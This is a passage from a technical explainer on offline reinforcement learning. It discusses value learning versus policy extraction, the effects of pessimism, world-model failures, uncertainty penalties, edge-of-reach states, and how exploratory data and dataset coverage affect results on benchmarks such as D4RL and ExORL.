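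They trained value networks with three methods, including IQL and SARSA, and then extracted policies from the same values in three ways. The first was IQL's weighted imitation. The second trained the actor to choose actions with high Q-values while penalizing it for departing from the data, as TD3+BC does. The third sampled actions from a policy trained to imitate the data and took the one with the highest value. By separately varying the amount of data used to train the values and the policies, they could see which was limiting performance. The experiment took 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

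The policy extraction method often mattered more than the value method. Seeking high Q-values with an imitation penalty matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's values and exploratory data on a walking robot, it scored 191, while weighted imitation scored 99. Weighted imitation can only mix actions that are in the data. When β is high, a few records also dominate it, because a record with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².

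The large AntMaze was an exception. Every extraction method scored 0 with SARSA's values, but with IQL's values the scores were 12, 17 and 24. No extraction method can recover a route that is missing from the values, so value learning was the main obstacle in the task that most needs stitching.

For the third cause, Park and colleagues let trained IQL agents continue learning by acting, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the six tasks, the agents' actions improved only in the states they visited themselves. Their accuracy stayed flat in states from the dataset, as if they had already learned what they could there from offline training. Adding noise to the actions of the experts who collected the data tended to help, even though it made the recorded actions worse, because the data then covered more states.

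These results don't show that extrapolation error is unimportant, because all three value methods in the study avoid unseen actions in their targets, which prevents the runaway values that ruined the first Hopper agents. Once a method prevents those values, the policy becomes a more common weak point. Researchers still disagree about how best to extract it. In most of Park and colleagues' settings, sampling from an imitator did worse than training the actor on Q-values, but Lin, Shan and colleagues got large gains in 2026 by sampling from a frozen imitator.

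### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a different reason to doubt that high scores come from accurate values. They trained ATAC, a pessimistic offline method, on three versions of D4RL's Hopper data, with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

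The policies trained on wrong rewards often scored much higher on the true reward than the behaviour policy or a policy trained to imitate it. Some even beat the policy trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that. Li and colleagues report the same effect with several other methods, including CQL and IQL, on dozens of datasets.

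Their explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Suppose every reward is 0, but the learner assigns a value of −100 to leaving the recorded states. At γ = 0.99, leaving after 10 steps is worth −90, leaving after 100 steps is worth −37, and never leaving is worth 0. The learner therefore stays in the recorded states for as long as it can. If the only long trajectories in the data are successful ones, the learner ends up behaving successfully.

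For example, in a grid with a key and a pool of lava, recording stopped early when an agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there. The longest recorded paths therefore ended at the key. A pessimistic learner found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, but an imitator trained on the same data failed.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method will do well if either the rewards are correct or the data have this favourable bias. They warn that the bias can also be unfavourable, in which case even the correct reward would not produce the intended behaviour.

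A good D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what actions are worth. Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards, so that researchers can subtract the part of the score that comes from staying within the data. They also question the usual advice to collect data as diverse as possible, although Park and colleagues' results support that advice. The two findings are compatible because wider coverage makes a better policy available to a learner with the true reward, but also allows more bad behavior that stays within the data, so errors in the reward do more damage.

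### One large step or several small ones

TD3+BC uses a penalty to keep its actor near the recorded actions. Weakening the penalty lets the actor move further but also lets it reach overrated actions. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) asked in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* whether the actor could safely go further by taking several small steps. Their "step" is one round of moving an actor away from a reference policy, whereas one-step methods in the earlier sense limit how often the learner improves its values.

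The method trains a chain of actors. The first stays near the recorded actions, as in TD3+BC, and each later one stays near the actor before it. A total step size T controls how far the chain may move, and each of K actors gets T/K. The standard TD3+BC setting corresponds to K = 1 and T = 1.25. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL locomotion datasets.

| Total step size T | One actor | Four actors |
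|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The chain made little difference at small step sizes. At larger ones, a single actor often failed, while four actors kept high scores over a much wider range of step sizes.

It is less clear why the chain improves scores. In a chain of four, only the first actor supplies actions for the Q-learning targets, and it takes a quarter of the total step. The targets therefore use actions closer to the data, which could account for much of the gain. In support of this explanation, when Choi and colleagues kept every later actor near the first one instead of its predecessor, scores rose on some tasks and fell on others, with almost no change on average. But for T between 2.5 and 10, the last actor in the normal chain still scored about 9 points more than the first, so the later steps also helped. With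 IQL's values and weighted imitation, extra steps sometimes ruined a policy that had been good after one step.

### What too much pessimism costs

A method that lowers the value of rare actions will sometimes reject the best one. The 5 per cent example shows how this happens in CQL even with unlimited data. Setting the gradient of the full loss to zero gives each action a value of

reward − α · [ softmax weight / share in the data − 1 ]

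With α = 0.1, the good action's value falls from 10 to about 8.1 and the ordinary action's rises from 1 to 1.1, so the learner still picks the good one. With α = 1, the values are about 1.38 and 1.45, and the learner picks the ordinary action. The ranking changes at α = 0.95. The greedy policy earns 10 below that threshold and 1 above it, which is less than the behaviour policy's 1.45.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related drop in performance on D4RL's mixtures of random and expert data. CQL's score fell on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah as the share of random data rose. The expert's actions then make up less of the dataset, so CQL penalizes them more heavily.

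According to Kumar and colleagues' theory, the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as the dataset grows, so a large dataset calls for a weaker penalty. But that threshold depends on constants that a user rarely knows. IQL has a milder version of the same drawback. At a low τ, it undervalues states where the best action is rare, and its weighted imitation still gives some probability to common but worse actions.

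### Choosing settings without new trials

α, τ, β and T all determine how far a learner may trust its estimates for rarely taken actions, and the best settings differ between datasets. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for locomotion and τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for the mazes, where they found a high expectile essential. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed parts of IQL one at a time and found five changes that each cut its total return by between 14 and 17 per cent. One was a high expectile, and others were the policy's learning rate and the scaling of rewards.

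Someone with only a dataset can't compare settings for CQL by running the policies, just as they can't for BCQ or TD3+BC. The training loss is a poor substitute because it measures the fit to recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues also list overfitting as an open problem for CQL and ask for a way to decide when to stop training, like validation error in supervised learning.

Fu and colleagues tried to make published scores more realistic by dividing D4RL's tasks into two groups. Researchers may tune settings by running policies on the first group, but must use the same settings on the second. Outside a benchmark, this approach requires a similar task where trials are safe, and the settings may not transfer. Choi and colleagues identified their best range of step sizes only after seeing the scores. When they chose T on two of the robots and tested it on the third, the results were mixed.

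## Learned simulators that fail outside the recorded states

CQL and IQL learn the values of actions directly from the records. A learner can instead use the records to build a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action, and then practise inside it. The simulator predicts an outcome for any action, including those the behaviour policy never took. It also trains on recorded outcomes instead of its own estimates, so this stage avoids the instability of bootstrapping.

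Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested in *MOPO* whether a simulator-based method could help a learner go beyond its data. They took records of the HalfCheetah robot learning to run and replaced the rewards with rewards for jumping while running. The best recorded episode earned 1,809 under the new rewards. Their method averaged 4,017, compared with 1,070 for the best method without a simulator.

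But a simulator's predictions are guesses wherever the records contain no data. In the two-world example, no record shows the reward for fast, so a simulator's prediction of it would be as arbitrary as the 5 in the learner's table.

### Three agents and 31 tasks

Chen, Shi and colleagues, in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied this problem with DreamerV3, a widely used system that learns almost entirely inside its own world model. DreamerV3 repeats three steps:

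1. It acts in the environment and adds the results to a replay buffer.
2. It trains the world model on sequences from the buffer. The model compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers, and predicts the next list, the reward and whether the episode continues.
3. It trains an actor and a critic on trajectories that the world model generates.

The actor also receives the compressed state when it acts in the real environment. A bad world model can therefore both mislead the policy during training and give it the wrong input afterwards.

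The tasks comprised 18 in simulated movement and control, eight with a robot arm, and five simplified Atari games. Each run lasted a million environment steps, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds. They compared three agents:

| Agent | Adds its own experience? | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Its own growing buffer |
| Passive | No | Random batches from the active agent's complete buffer |
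| Tandem | No | The active agent's batches, in the same order |

The tandem agent here corresponds to the one that Ostrovski and colleagues called "passive" in their Atari experiment.

Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran each policy for four test episodes. They recorded the total reward and the *world-model loss*, which combines the model's errors in predicting the next state, the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues. They measured each agent's loss on the states its own policy reached, so a high loss could mean that the policy had left the part of the environment the model had learned to predict.

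Both offline agents generally scored lower than the active agent and had a much higher loss. The tandem agent did especially badly. The passive agent sometimes improved faster at first, because its data included successful episodes from the start, but its performance often became unstable later.

### How an agent gets lost in a maze

In one task, the agent must move a ball from the top left of a maze to a marker at the bottom right, and only the active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells and counted how often each cell appeared in the replay buffer. Along the path each trained agent took, the median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. All three learned from the same buffer, so the counts differ only because the offline agents went to places the active agent had rarely visited.

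Chen and colleagues explain the failure as a cycle that starts during training:

1. The world model predicts too much reward somewhere, and the policy shifts towards it. An offline agent collects no data there to correct the model.
2. In the test, the policy heads the wrong way, even in cells with plenty of data where the model's predictions are still accurate.
3. The ball enters an unfamiliar part of the maze, and the model's compressed state no longer matches the real one. In one episode, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal when it was still far away.
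4. The policy responds to the wrong state and moves the ball further into unfamiliar territory.

The ball sometimes returned to a familiar cell by chance. This did not save the episode, because the policy was unreliable there too.

The step-by-step evidence comes from single test episodes in two tasks. The early wrong turn was clear in the maze but hard to identify in the other task, where the simulated cheetah eventually turned over. A wider comparison supports the first step, since in several tasks the offline agents' critics predicted high returns at the start of episodes whose actual returns were low. This gap is an imperfect sign of failure, though, because the active agent's prediction error was also larger than its actual return in a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object.

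### Giving the offline agents the active agent's model

To test whether the world model or the policy was at fault, Chen and colleagues gave offline agents the active agent's world model. A tandem agent copied that model at every training step, so only its actor and critic differed from the active agent's. A passive agent used the final version throughout training.

The tandem and passive agents both still did worse than the active agent, and the gap varied by task. Copying the model almost closed the gap for the tandem agent in a hopping task, but a large gap remained for a four-legged robot. The passive agent did not benefit similarly from the frozen final model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the world model and the policy both contribute to the failure.

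The active agent's model was corrected in the states that agent's policy visited, but a policy with different starting weights can reach other states where the model is still wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a model good enough for one policy can be inadequate for another. It doesn't show how an offline policy would perform with a perfect simulator.

### Changing what the data contain

Passive agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's buffer, which contained mostly skilled behaviour, generally scored lower and had a higher loss than agents trained on the same amount of data from the whole buffer. Like the Hopper experts' data, the second half contained little about what happens after a mistake.

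To get broader data, the researchers used Plan2Explore, a method that trains several predictors and rewards an agent for reaching states where the predictors disagree. The active agent collected data with this exploration policy while training a separate policy for the task. Passive agents trained on this data generally did better than the active agent that collected it, and on some tasks they matched an active agent that had pursued the task reward throughout.

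Pure exploration worked badly on harder tasks, such as making the four-legged robot run, because much of the data had nothing to do with the task. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a mixed reward for data collection:

r = w_task · r_task + w_expl · r_disagreement

The two weights add up to 1. An exploration weight of 0.5 worked best for the four-legged robot, and 0.9 worked best for the maze and the pick-and-place task. Someone collecting a dataset would have to choose the weight before knowing which value suits the task.

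### What the 6 per cent figure measures

The researchers also let passive agents add some experience of their own. On a fixed schedule, adding experience equal to 10 per cent of the data was enough for them to match the active agent's performance. With 1 per cent, training fluctuated widely on some tasks, and the agent occasionally did worse than with no added experience.

An adaptive version added data only when the world model seemed to be failing. Every 5,000 steps, it computed

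ratio = model loss on the agent's test episodes / model loss on episodes in the buffer

The agent collected 2,000 new steps if its loss in testing was more than 1.35 times its loss on the buffer. With a buffer loss of 1.0, a testing loss of 2.0 would trigger collection, but a loss of 1.2 would not.

The paper's main result is that this agent recovers the active agent's performance with additional environment interactions amounting to "just 6 %" of its offline dataset. The exact figure is 5.67 per cent, the number of steps added to the buffer divided by the number already in it, averaged over the 31 tasks. It ranged from zero in two tasks to 20.31 per cent in one where an arm reaches for a target. These steps were added to the active agent's entire training history, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can learn a task from 6 per cent of the usual experience.

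The figure also leaves out the test episodes used to compute the ratio. There are 200 checks in the course of a million steps, each with four episodes. At 500 steps per episode, as in the maze, the checks use 400,000 steps in the real environment, several times the number added to the buffer. Chen and colleagues note that checking less often would use fewer steps, and that a fully offline measure would be preferable.

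### What model loss and visit counts can miss

Model loss mixes *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing data, with *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. More records would reduce only the epistemic part.

Suppose that in a familiar cell of a maze, the ball moves one cell left or right with equal probability. The best single prediction is no movement, which has a squared error of 1 every time, even after a million records. In an unfamiliar cell where the ball always moves the same way, a model's prediction might be off by half a cell. Its squared error would then be 0.25, a quarter of the error in the familiar cell.

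Chen and colleagues call the loss a "pessimistic indicator" because it can be high even when the agent performs well. This may happen because the exact outcome doesn't matter for the task, or because the policy chooses a good action by luck. But the loss can also be low when the agent performs badly. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, a passive agent played badly despite a low loss, possibly because a collision returned it to a familiar starting position before errors could build up. Broad exploration data can also produce a low loss and a poor policy if the model predicts well everywhere but the data contain few examples of success.

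Researchers can use visit counts to tell missing data from randomness, but only if they can divide the state into cells, which is easy for a ball in a maze and impractical for camera images. Visit counts also don't account for generalisation. If the ball moves the same way in every open corridor, a model can correctly predict its movement in a corridor with no visits.

### Two ways to distrust a simulator

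An offline learner can't compute the loss for an action that nobody took, because the loss depends on the real outcome. But it can train an ensemble of world models. As with Q-networks, strong disagreement among the models is a sign of missing data, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Two methods from 2020 use estimates from such an ensemble to make the simulator pessimistic.

MOPO, the method from the jumping experiment, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

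r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that error. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is at least as high as its return in the penalised simulator.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead. They measure the largest difference between any two models' predictions of the next state:

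disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the predictions of models i and j. If the result exceeds a threshold, the simulator sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it receives −κ at every step and can never leave. HALT is therefore worth −κ/(1 − γ), and an action that leads there is worth r(s, a) − γκ/(1 − γ).

Suppose that in state M of the two-world example, the simulator predicts 2 for slow and 5 for fast, with uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 2 respectively. For simplicity, both methods use the same scores, with γ = 0.9 and κ = 10.

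| Method | Value of slow | Value of fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 2 | 5 | Fast |
| MOPO, λ = 1 | 1.9 | 3 | Fast |
| MOPO, λ = 2 | 1.8 | 1 | Slow |
| MOReL, threshold 1 | 2 | 5 − 90 = −85 | Slow |
| MOReL, threshold 3 | 2 | 5 | Fast |

As with CQL, the setting decides the choice.

MOPO and MOReL differ more on longer paths. If a route has three uncertain steps before a large reward, MOPO subtracts a penalty for each step, but the total reward may still be high enough to justify the route. MOReL ends the simulated episode at the first uncertain step. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy may benefit from taking a few risky steps and then returning to familiar states.

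On 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. MOPO scored only 23.7 on Hopper's medium-expert data, where plain imitation scored 111.9. Kidambi and colleagues also trained a policy in a simulator without the HALT state. The policy often did as well as BCQ or BEAR at first, but its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, while training with HALT was much steadier.

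### How well the penalties track real errors

MOPO's proof requires an error estimate that is never too low, which nobody can compute without knowing the true environment. In practice, each model predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. Like model loss, it also confuses randomness in the environment with error in the model. In the cell where the ball moves left or right at random, every well-trained model would predict an average movement of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. MOPO would penalise the cell heavily, while MOReL's measure would be close to zero because the averages agree.

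Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely such scores follow the real prediction error. They trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on others from the same robot. They then trained policies in the simulator without a penalty, picked the policies whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their simulated actions in the real environment. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the score puts the errors in the correct order and 0 means no relationship.

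| Score | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the spread of the models' mean predictions with the randomness each model predicts. It did slightly better than the scores MOPO and MOReL use, but in HalfCheetah all three became less reliable on policies that exploited the simulator's errors, where warnings matter most.

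The scores detected large prediction errors better than they detected distance from the data. Lu and colleagues found that an ensemble could assign low uncertainty to predictions far from any record. This is useful if the prediction is right, because the learner can then safely go beyond the data. But models trained on the same records can also make the same wrong prediction, as the Q-networks did on Hopper. All these tests used environments without randomness, so they can't show how often a score is high because of chance rather than missing data.

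When Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO's settings separately for each of 12 datasets, the best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39 and the best length of simulated trajectory from 5 to 47 steps. Tuning raised MOPO's average score from 34.2 to 65.2. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

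### Errors with a perfect simulator

These penalties are based on the assumption that an inaccurate simulator causes the failure. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on MOBILE, a later method that penalises uncertain predictions, by replacing the learned simulator with the real one and changing nothing else.

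| D4RL data | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, perfect simulator | RAVL, perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Perfect predictions made MOBILE fail on Hopper and Walker2d. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty is zero, and MOPO and MOReL would reduce to the same procedure without a penalty.

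The cause is that the simulated trajectories, or *rollouts*, are short. Prediction errors accumulate over a long rollout, so these methods usually start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps. Suppose the recorded states are positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, an agent can move one position per step, and each rollout lasts five steps. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step of a rollout, so it never tries an action there.

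Q-learning still uses the value of position 15 to compute the target for moving there from 14. But it updates a position's value only when the agent acts from there, so the value of 15 stays at whatever the network outputs. If that value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the value of moving right is 99 too high at position 14 and about 95 too high at position 10. The policy then heads for position 15. Sims and colleagues call such positions *edge-of-reach* states, which some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier.

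The driver's logbook was missing an action on the hill road, and this data is similarly missing what happens after the state where the rollout always stops. More rollouts of the same length would not help, because they would stop there too.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small environment where a point moves around a plane. Full episodes lasted 30 steps, but the learner trained on perfectly accurate ten-step rollouts. Its value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, about 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the learner mastered the task.

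On D4RL, the runaway Q-values passed 10¹⁰. For exaggerated rewards in the learned simulator to explain this, they would have to be around 10⁸ per step, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were close to the real ones.

The proposed remedy, RAVL, trains at least ten Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate in the target. Taking a minimum had failed to control Q-values on Hopper in the CQL experiments, but RAVL also trains its networks to differ. Because the agent can try its own actions in the simulator, the networks' estimates differ mainly at edge-of-reach states. Using the lowest estimate therefore penalises mainly those states, which leaves the policy freer to depart from the behaviour policy than it would be without a simulator.

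Sims and colleagues argue that MOPO and similar methods work on D4RL mostly by accident, because their uncertainty scores tend to be higher near edge-of-reach states. The evidence for this link is moderate. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.49 with the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks. D4RL's robots are also unusually easy to simulate, and Sims and colleagues expect prediction errors to matter more elsewhere. DreamerV3 also trains on short simulated trajectories, so edge-of-reach states may explain part of what Chen and colleagues attributed to the policy, but their experiments did not test this.

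### Longer rollouts without a penalty

A longer rollout gives less weight to the value estimate at its end. In a target with H simulated rewards, that estimate is multiplied by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 and less than 1 per cent after 512. However, prediction errors can build up over a longer rollout.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, handle this by continuing each rollout until the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, without lowering any reward. Their method, NEUBAY, often used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. It was competitive with leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set the best result on seven. Versions with short rollouts badly overestimated values. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses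 a similar stopping rule, based on disagreement among five prediction networks.

NEUBAY also treats the ensemble as a set of possible worlds and trains a policy that does well on average across them. Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. In the data, the first machine pays out half the time and nobody has played the second. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, a learner plays the first machine forever. Their agent briefly tries the second machine after deployment and keeps playing it if it pays more. The agent earns slightly less than the cautious learner if the second machine is worse and much more if it is better. This approach suits only problems where trying an uncertain action in the real world is acceptable.

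## Data collected by deliberate exploration

The methods so far try to limit the harm from missing actions. A researcher who controls data collection can instead collect data on those actions before training starts. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with a framework called ExORL, short for "exploratory data for offline RL".

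### Collect, relabel, learn

ExORL has three stages.

1. **Collect.** An agent explores a simulated environment without any task reward, in most experiments for a million steps. The record contains states, actions and next states.
2. **Relabel.** The researchers choose a task and apply its reward function to every recorded transition.
3. **Learn.** An offline algorithm trains on the labelled transitions, and the researchers test its policy in the simulator.

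A transition in which a simulated cheetah moves backwards quickly gets no reward when the task is running forwards but a high reward when the task is running backwards, so one record can serve both tasks. Relabelling a record with a new reward requires the record to contain whatever that reward depends on. For example, a hospital record that ends at discharge can't be relabelled with a reward for surviving another year.

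Without a task, the agent needs another reason to go somewhere new. Yarats and colleagues compared nine ways of collecting data:

| Approach | Methods | What the agent seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | ICM, RND, Disagreement | States that its predictive models get wrong or disagree about |
| State coverage | APT, ProtoRL | States unlike those it has already visited |
| Skills | DIAYN, SMM, APS | A varied set of behaviours |
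| Random | Uniformly random actions | Nothing |

The 12 tasks included swinging up a pole, reaching with a robot arm, steering a point through a maze, and making a two-legged walker stand, walk, run or flip. Five algorithms learned from the data. Three were specialised offline methods: TD3+BC, CQL and CRR. CRR imitates only the recorded actions that its critic rates highly. The other two were behavioural cloning and ordinary TD3, which has no protection against unseen actions.

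### Why ordinary TD3 did best

TD3 usually outperformed all three specialised methods on the pole, cheetah and robot-arm tasks. On D4RL, by contrast, TD3 without its imitation penalty performed poorly on most datasets. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data make extrapolation errors less severe and give the learner more paths to piece together. They did not compare predicted values with actual returns, so the experiment doesn't show how much the errors shrank.

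The imitation penalty may also do more harm on exploratory data. Suppose the recorded values of one torque are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average squared distance from them is 0.33 for a torque of 0 and 1.33 for a torque of 1. With TD3+BC's usual setting, the actor selects 1 over 0 only if the Q-value of 1 is higher by more than 1/2.5 = 0.4 times the average absolute Q-value. The penalty therefore pulls the robot towards applying no torque, which is rarely useful for running.

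TD3+BC becomes TD3 as the weight of its imitation term approaches zero, so a small enough weight should remove most of the difference. Yarats and colleagues tuned the specialised methods on data from a TD3 agent learning to run. The result is therefore good evidence that settings suited to such data can be too strict for exploratory data, but weaker evidence against the methods.

Exploration could also miss the useful part of the environment. On the robot-arm task, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which sent the arm to positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward. On the cheetah task, no dataset led to a near-optimal policy, probably because the cheetah rarely ran fast during exploration.

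### One record for several tasks

A single exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking with the walker, though running remained further from the best possible score. The researchers compared exploratory data from ProtoRL with the training history of a TD3 agent that had learned to stand. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 performed 106 per cent better with the ProtoRL data than with the standing agent's data. Three of those four tasks were new to the standing agent, so the figure mostly measures transfer to other tasks.

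They also tried rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploration and a task, a mixture that *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* later used for world models. Data collected this way for standing helped with walking, but data collected for running forwards did not help enough with running backwards. The two running tasks take the cheetah through very different states.

Combining separate datasets worked better. The researchers kept the total at a million transitions and varied the exploratory share. On the new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25 per cent exploratory data as with 100 per cent. On the original tasks, a fairly small exploratory share let TD3 match TD3+BC trained on task data alone. These results cover only two pairs of tasks, but they suggest that adding a modest amount of exploratory data to a large task-specific dataset could help a lot.

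Performance generally improved as the amount of data grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. Early transitions also mattered, since training on only the later part of an ICM agent's record reduced performance. Researchers still use the ExORL datasets to test agents that must handle new tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), for example, pretrains on the RND data from four environments.

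### Full training histories on Atari

An agent's training history can contain much of this variety without a separate exploration stage. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every transition, producing 300 datasets of about 50 million transitions each.

The full training history starts with nearly random play and includes every later stage of learning. The replay buffer in the tandem experiments held only the latest million transitions, a fiftieth as many, from recent versions of the agent. An expert's record could be as large as the full history, but it would come from one policy that makes few mistakes.

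Agarwal and colleagues trained new agents on these histories without any policy constraint or pessimism. In the table, 100 per cent is the score of the fully trained DQN agent that had played the game, and 0 is the score of random play.

| Offline learner | Median score | Games in which it beat the fully trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
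| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

REM, which the paper introduces, trains many Q-value estimates and combines them with new random weights at each update. Changing only DQN's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, raised the median score by 28 points. The learning algorithm therefore explains some of the differences between studies of offline failure.

The researchers found further evidence of this on simulated robots when they repeated a version of Fujimoto and colleagues' "final buffer" experiment, in which offline DDPG had failed. TD3 did about as well as BCQ and outperformed the DDPG agent that had collected the data.

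Two more Atari tests examined the amount of data and its quality separately. With a random 10 per cent of the recorded episodes, about five million transitions, QR-DQN and REM roughly matched the fully trained agent on most of the five games tested. With 1 per cent they did much worse, although the sample still came from every stage of training. In the second test, the researchers trained agents on only the first 20 million of 200 million game frames, which contain mostly poor play. On most games, these offline agents outperformed the best policy in those frames.

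These scores are somewhat optimistic for a true offline learner. Performance eventually fell with further training, and Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop by running the policies in the games.

### Measuring quality and coverage

In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues, 2021), the researchers propose two numbers for describing a dataset. *Trajectory quality* (TQ) measures how well the behaviour policy performed:

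TQ = (average return in the data − random policy's average return) / (expert's average return − random policy's average return)

*State-action coverage* (SACo) measures how many different things it tried:

SACo = distinct state-action pairs in the data / distinct pairs in a reference dataset of the same size

Their reference is the complete training history of an online agent, which they expect to be the most varied dataset.

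Suppose an expert scores 10 per episode in a small grid and a random policy scores 2. A reference dataset of 40 moves contains 32 distinct state-action pairs. Two other datasets each have five episodes of eight moves. The narrow one repeats the expert's route five times. The broad one contains 28 distinct pairs, and its episodes score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Dataset | Average return | TQ | Distinct pairs | SACo |
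|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and expert | 10 | (10 − 2)/8 = 1 | 8 | 8/32 = 0.25 |
| Broad and mediocre | 4 | (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25 | 28 | 28/32 = 0.875 |

Copying the narrow dataset earns 10. Copying the broad dataset would probably earn much less, but a learner that uses the rewards recorded in the broad dataset might combine good parts of different episodes and earn more than 6.

Schweighofer and colleagues built 150 datasets from six environments and trained nine algorithms on each. Behavioural cloning did well only when trajectory quality was high. DQN, QR-DQN and REM needed high state-action coverage. BCQ, CQL and CRR did well when either measure was high or both were moderate. Their advantage over DQN, QR-DQN and REM was largest on data with high trajectory quality and low coverage. The researchers scored each run by the best policy it produced at any point, which required running the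 policies.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) supports this pattern. Covering more state-action pairs in the datasets greatly improved offline DQN but did not substantially improve CQL.

### What the count leaves out

Suppose a third dataset also has 28 distinct pairs, all in a corner of the grid that the expert never visits. Its SACo is 0.875, the same as the broad dataset's, but no learner can use it to find the expert's route. The exploration methods that sent the robot arm outside its workspace had a similar problem. Coverage coefficients in the theory literature avoid this problem by weighting the pairs that a particular target policy would visit.

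SACo also counts each state-action pair once, no matter how many records contain it. A single record is enough to learn a pair's outcome in the deterministic environments that Schweighofer and colleagues studied, but not where outcomes are random.

In continuous environments, almost every recorded state is new. A million steps by an expert robot and a million by a random one would each contain about a million distinct state-action pairs, so SACo would be close to 1 for both. Rounding the measurements would make the count depend on how coarse the rounding is. With ten intervals per number, the point in ExORL's maze, which has four state numbers and two action numbers, has a million possible state-action cells. The walker has 18 state numbers and six action numbers, which gives 10²⁴ cells, and any practical dataset would leave nearly all of those empty.

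*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy covers actions well only in the states it can reach, so a dataset with a high count can still be missing states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds no unambiguous measure of dataset quality and ranks ExORL datasets by how well an offline TD3 agent performs after training on them. That ranking depends on the algorithm and task, and computing it requires a simulator.

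### Random schedules as training data

Random data can still be the best choice if random actions reach the same stages of a task as skilled ones. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, found this in factory scheduling, where a policy repeatedly assigns a waiting operation to a free machine. They trained CDQAC, an offline method with a CQL penalty, on schedules from four sources. The last column shows how much longer CDQAC's schedules took than the best known ones.

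| Source of schedules | TQ | SACo | Excess time after training |
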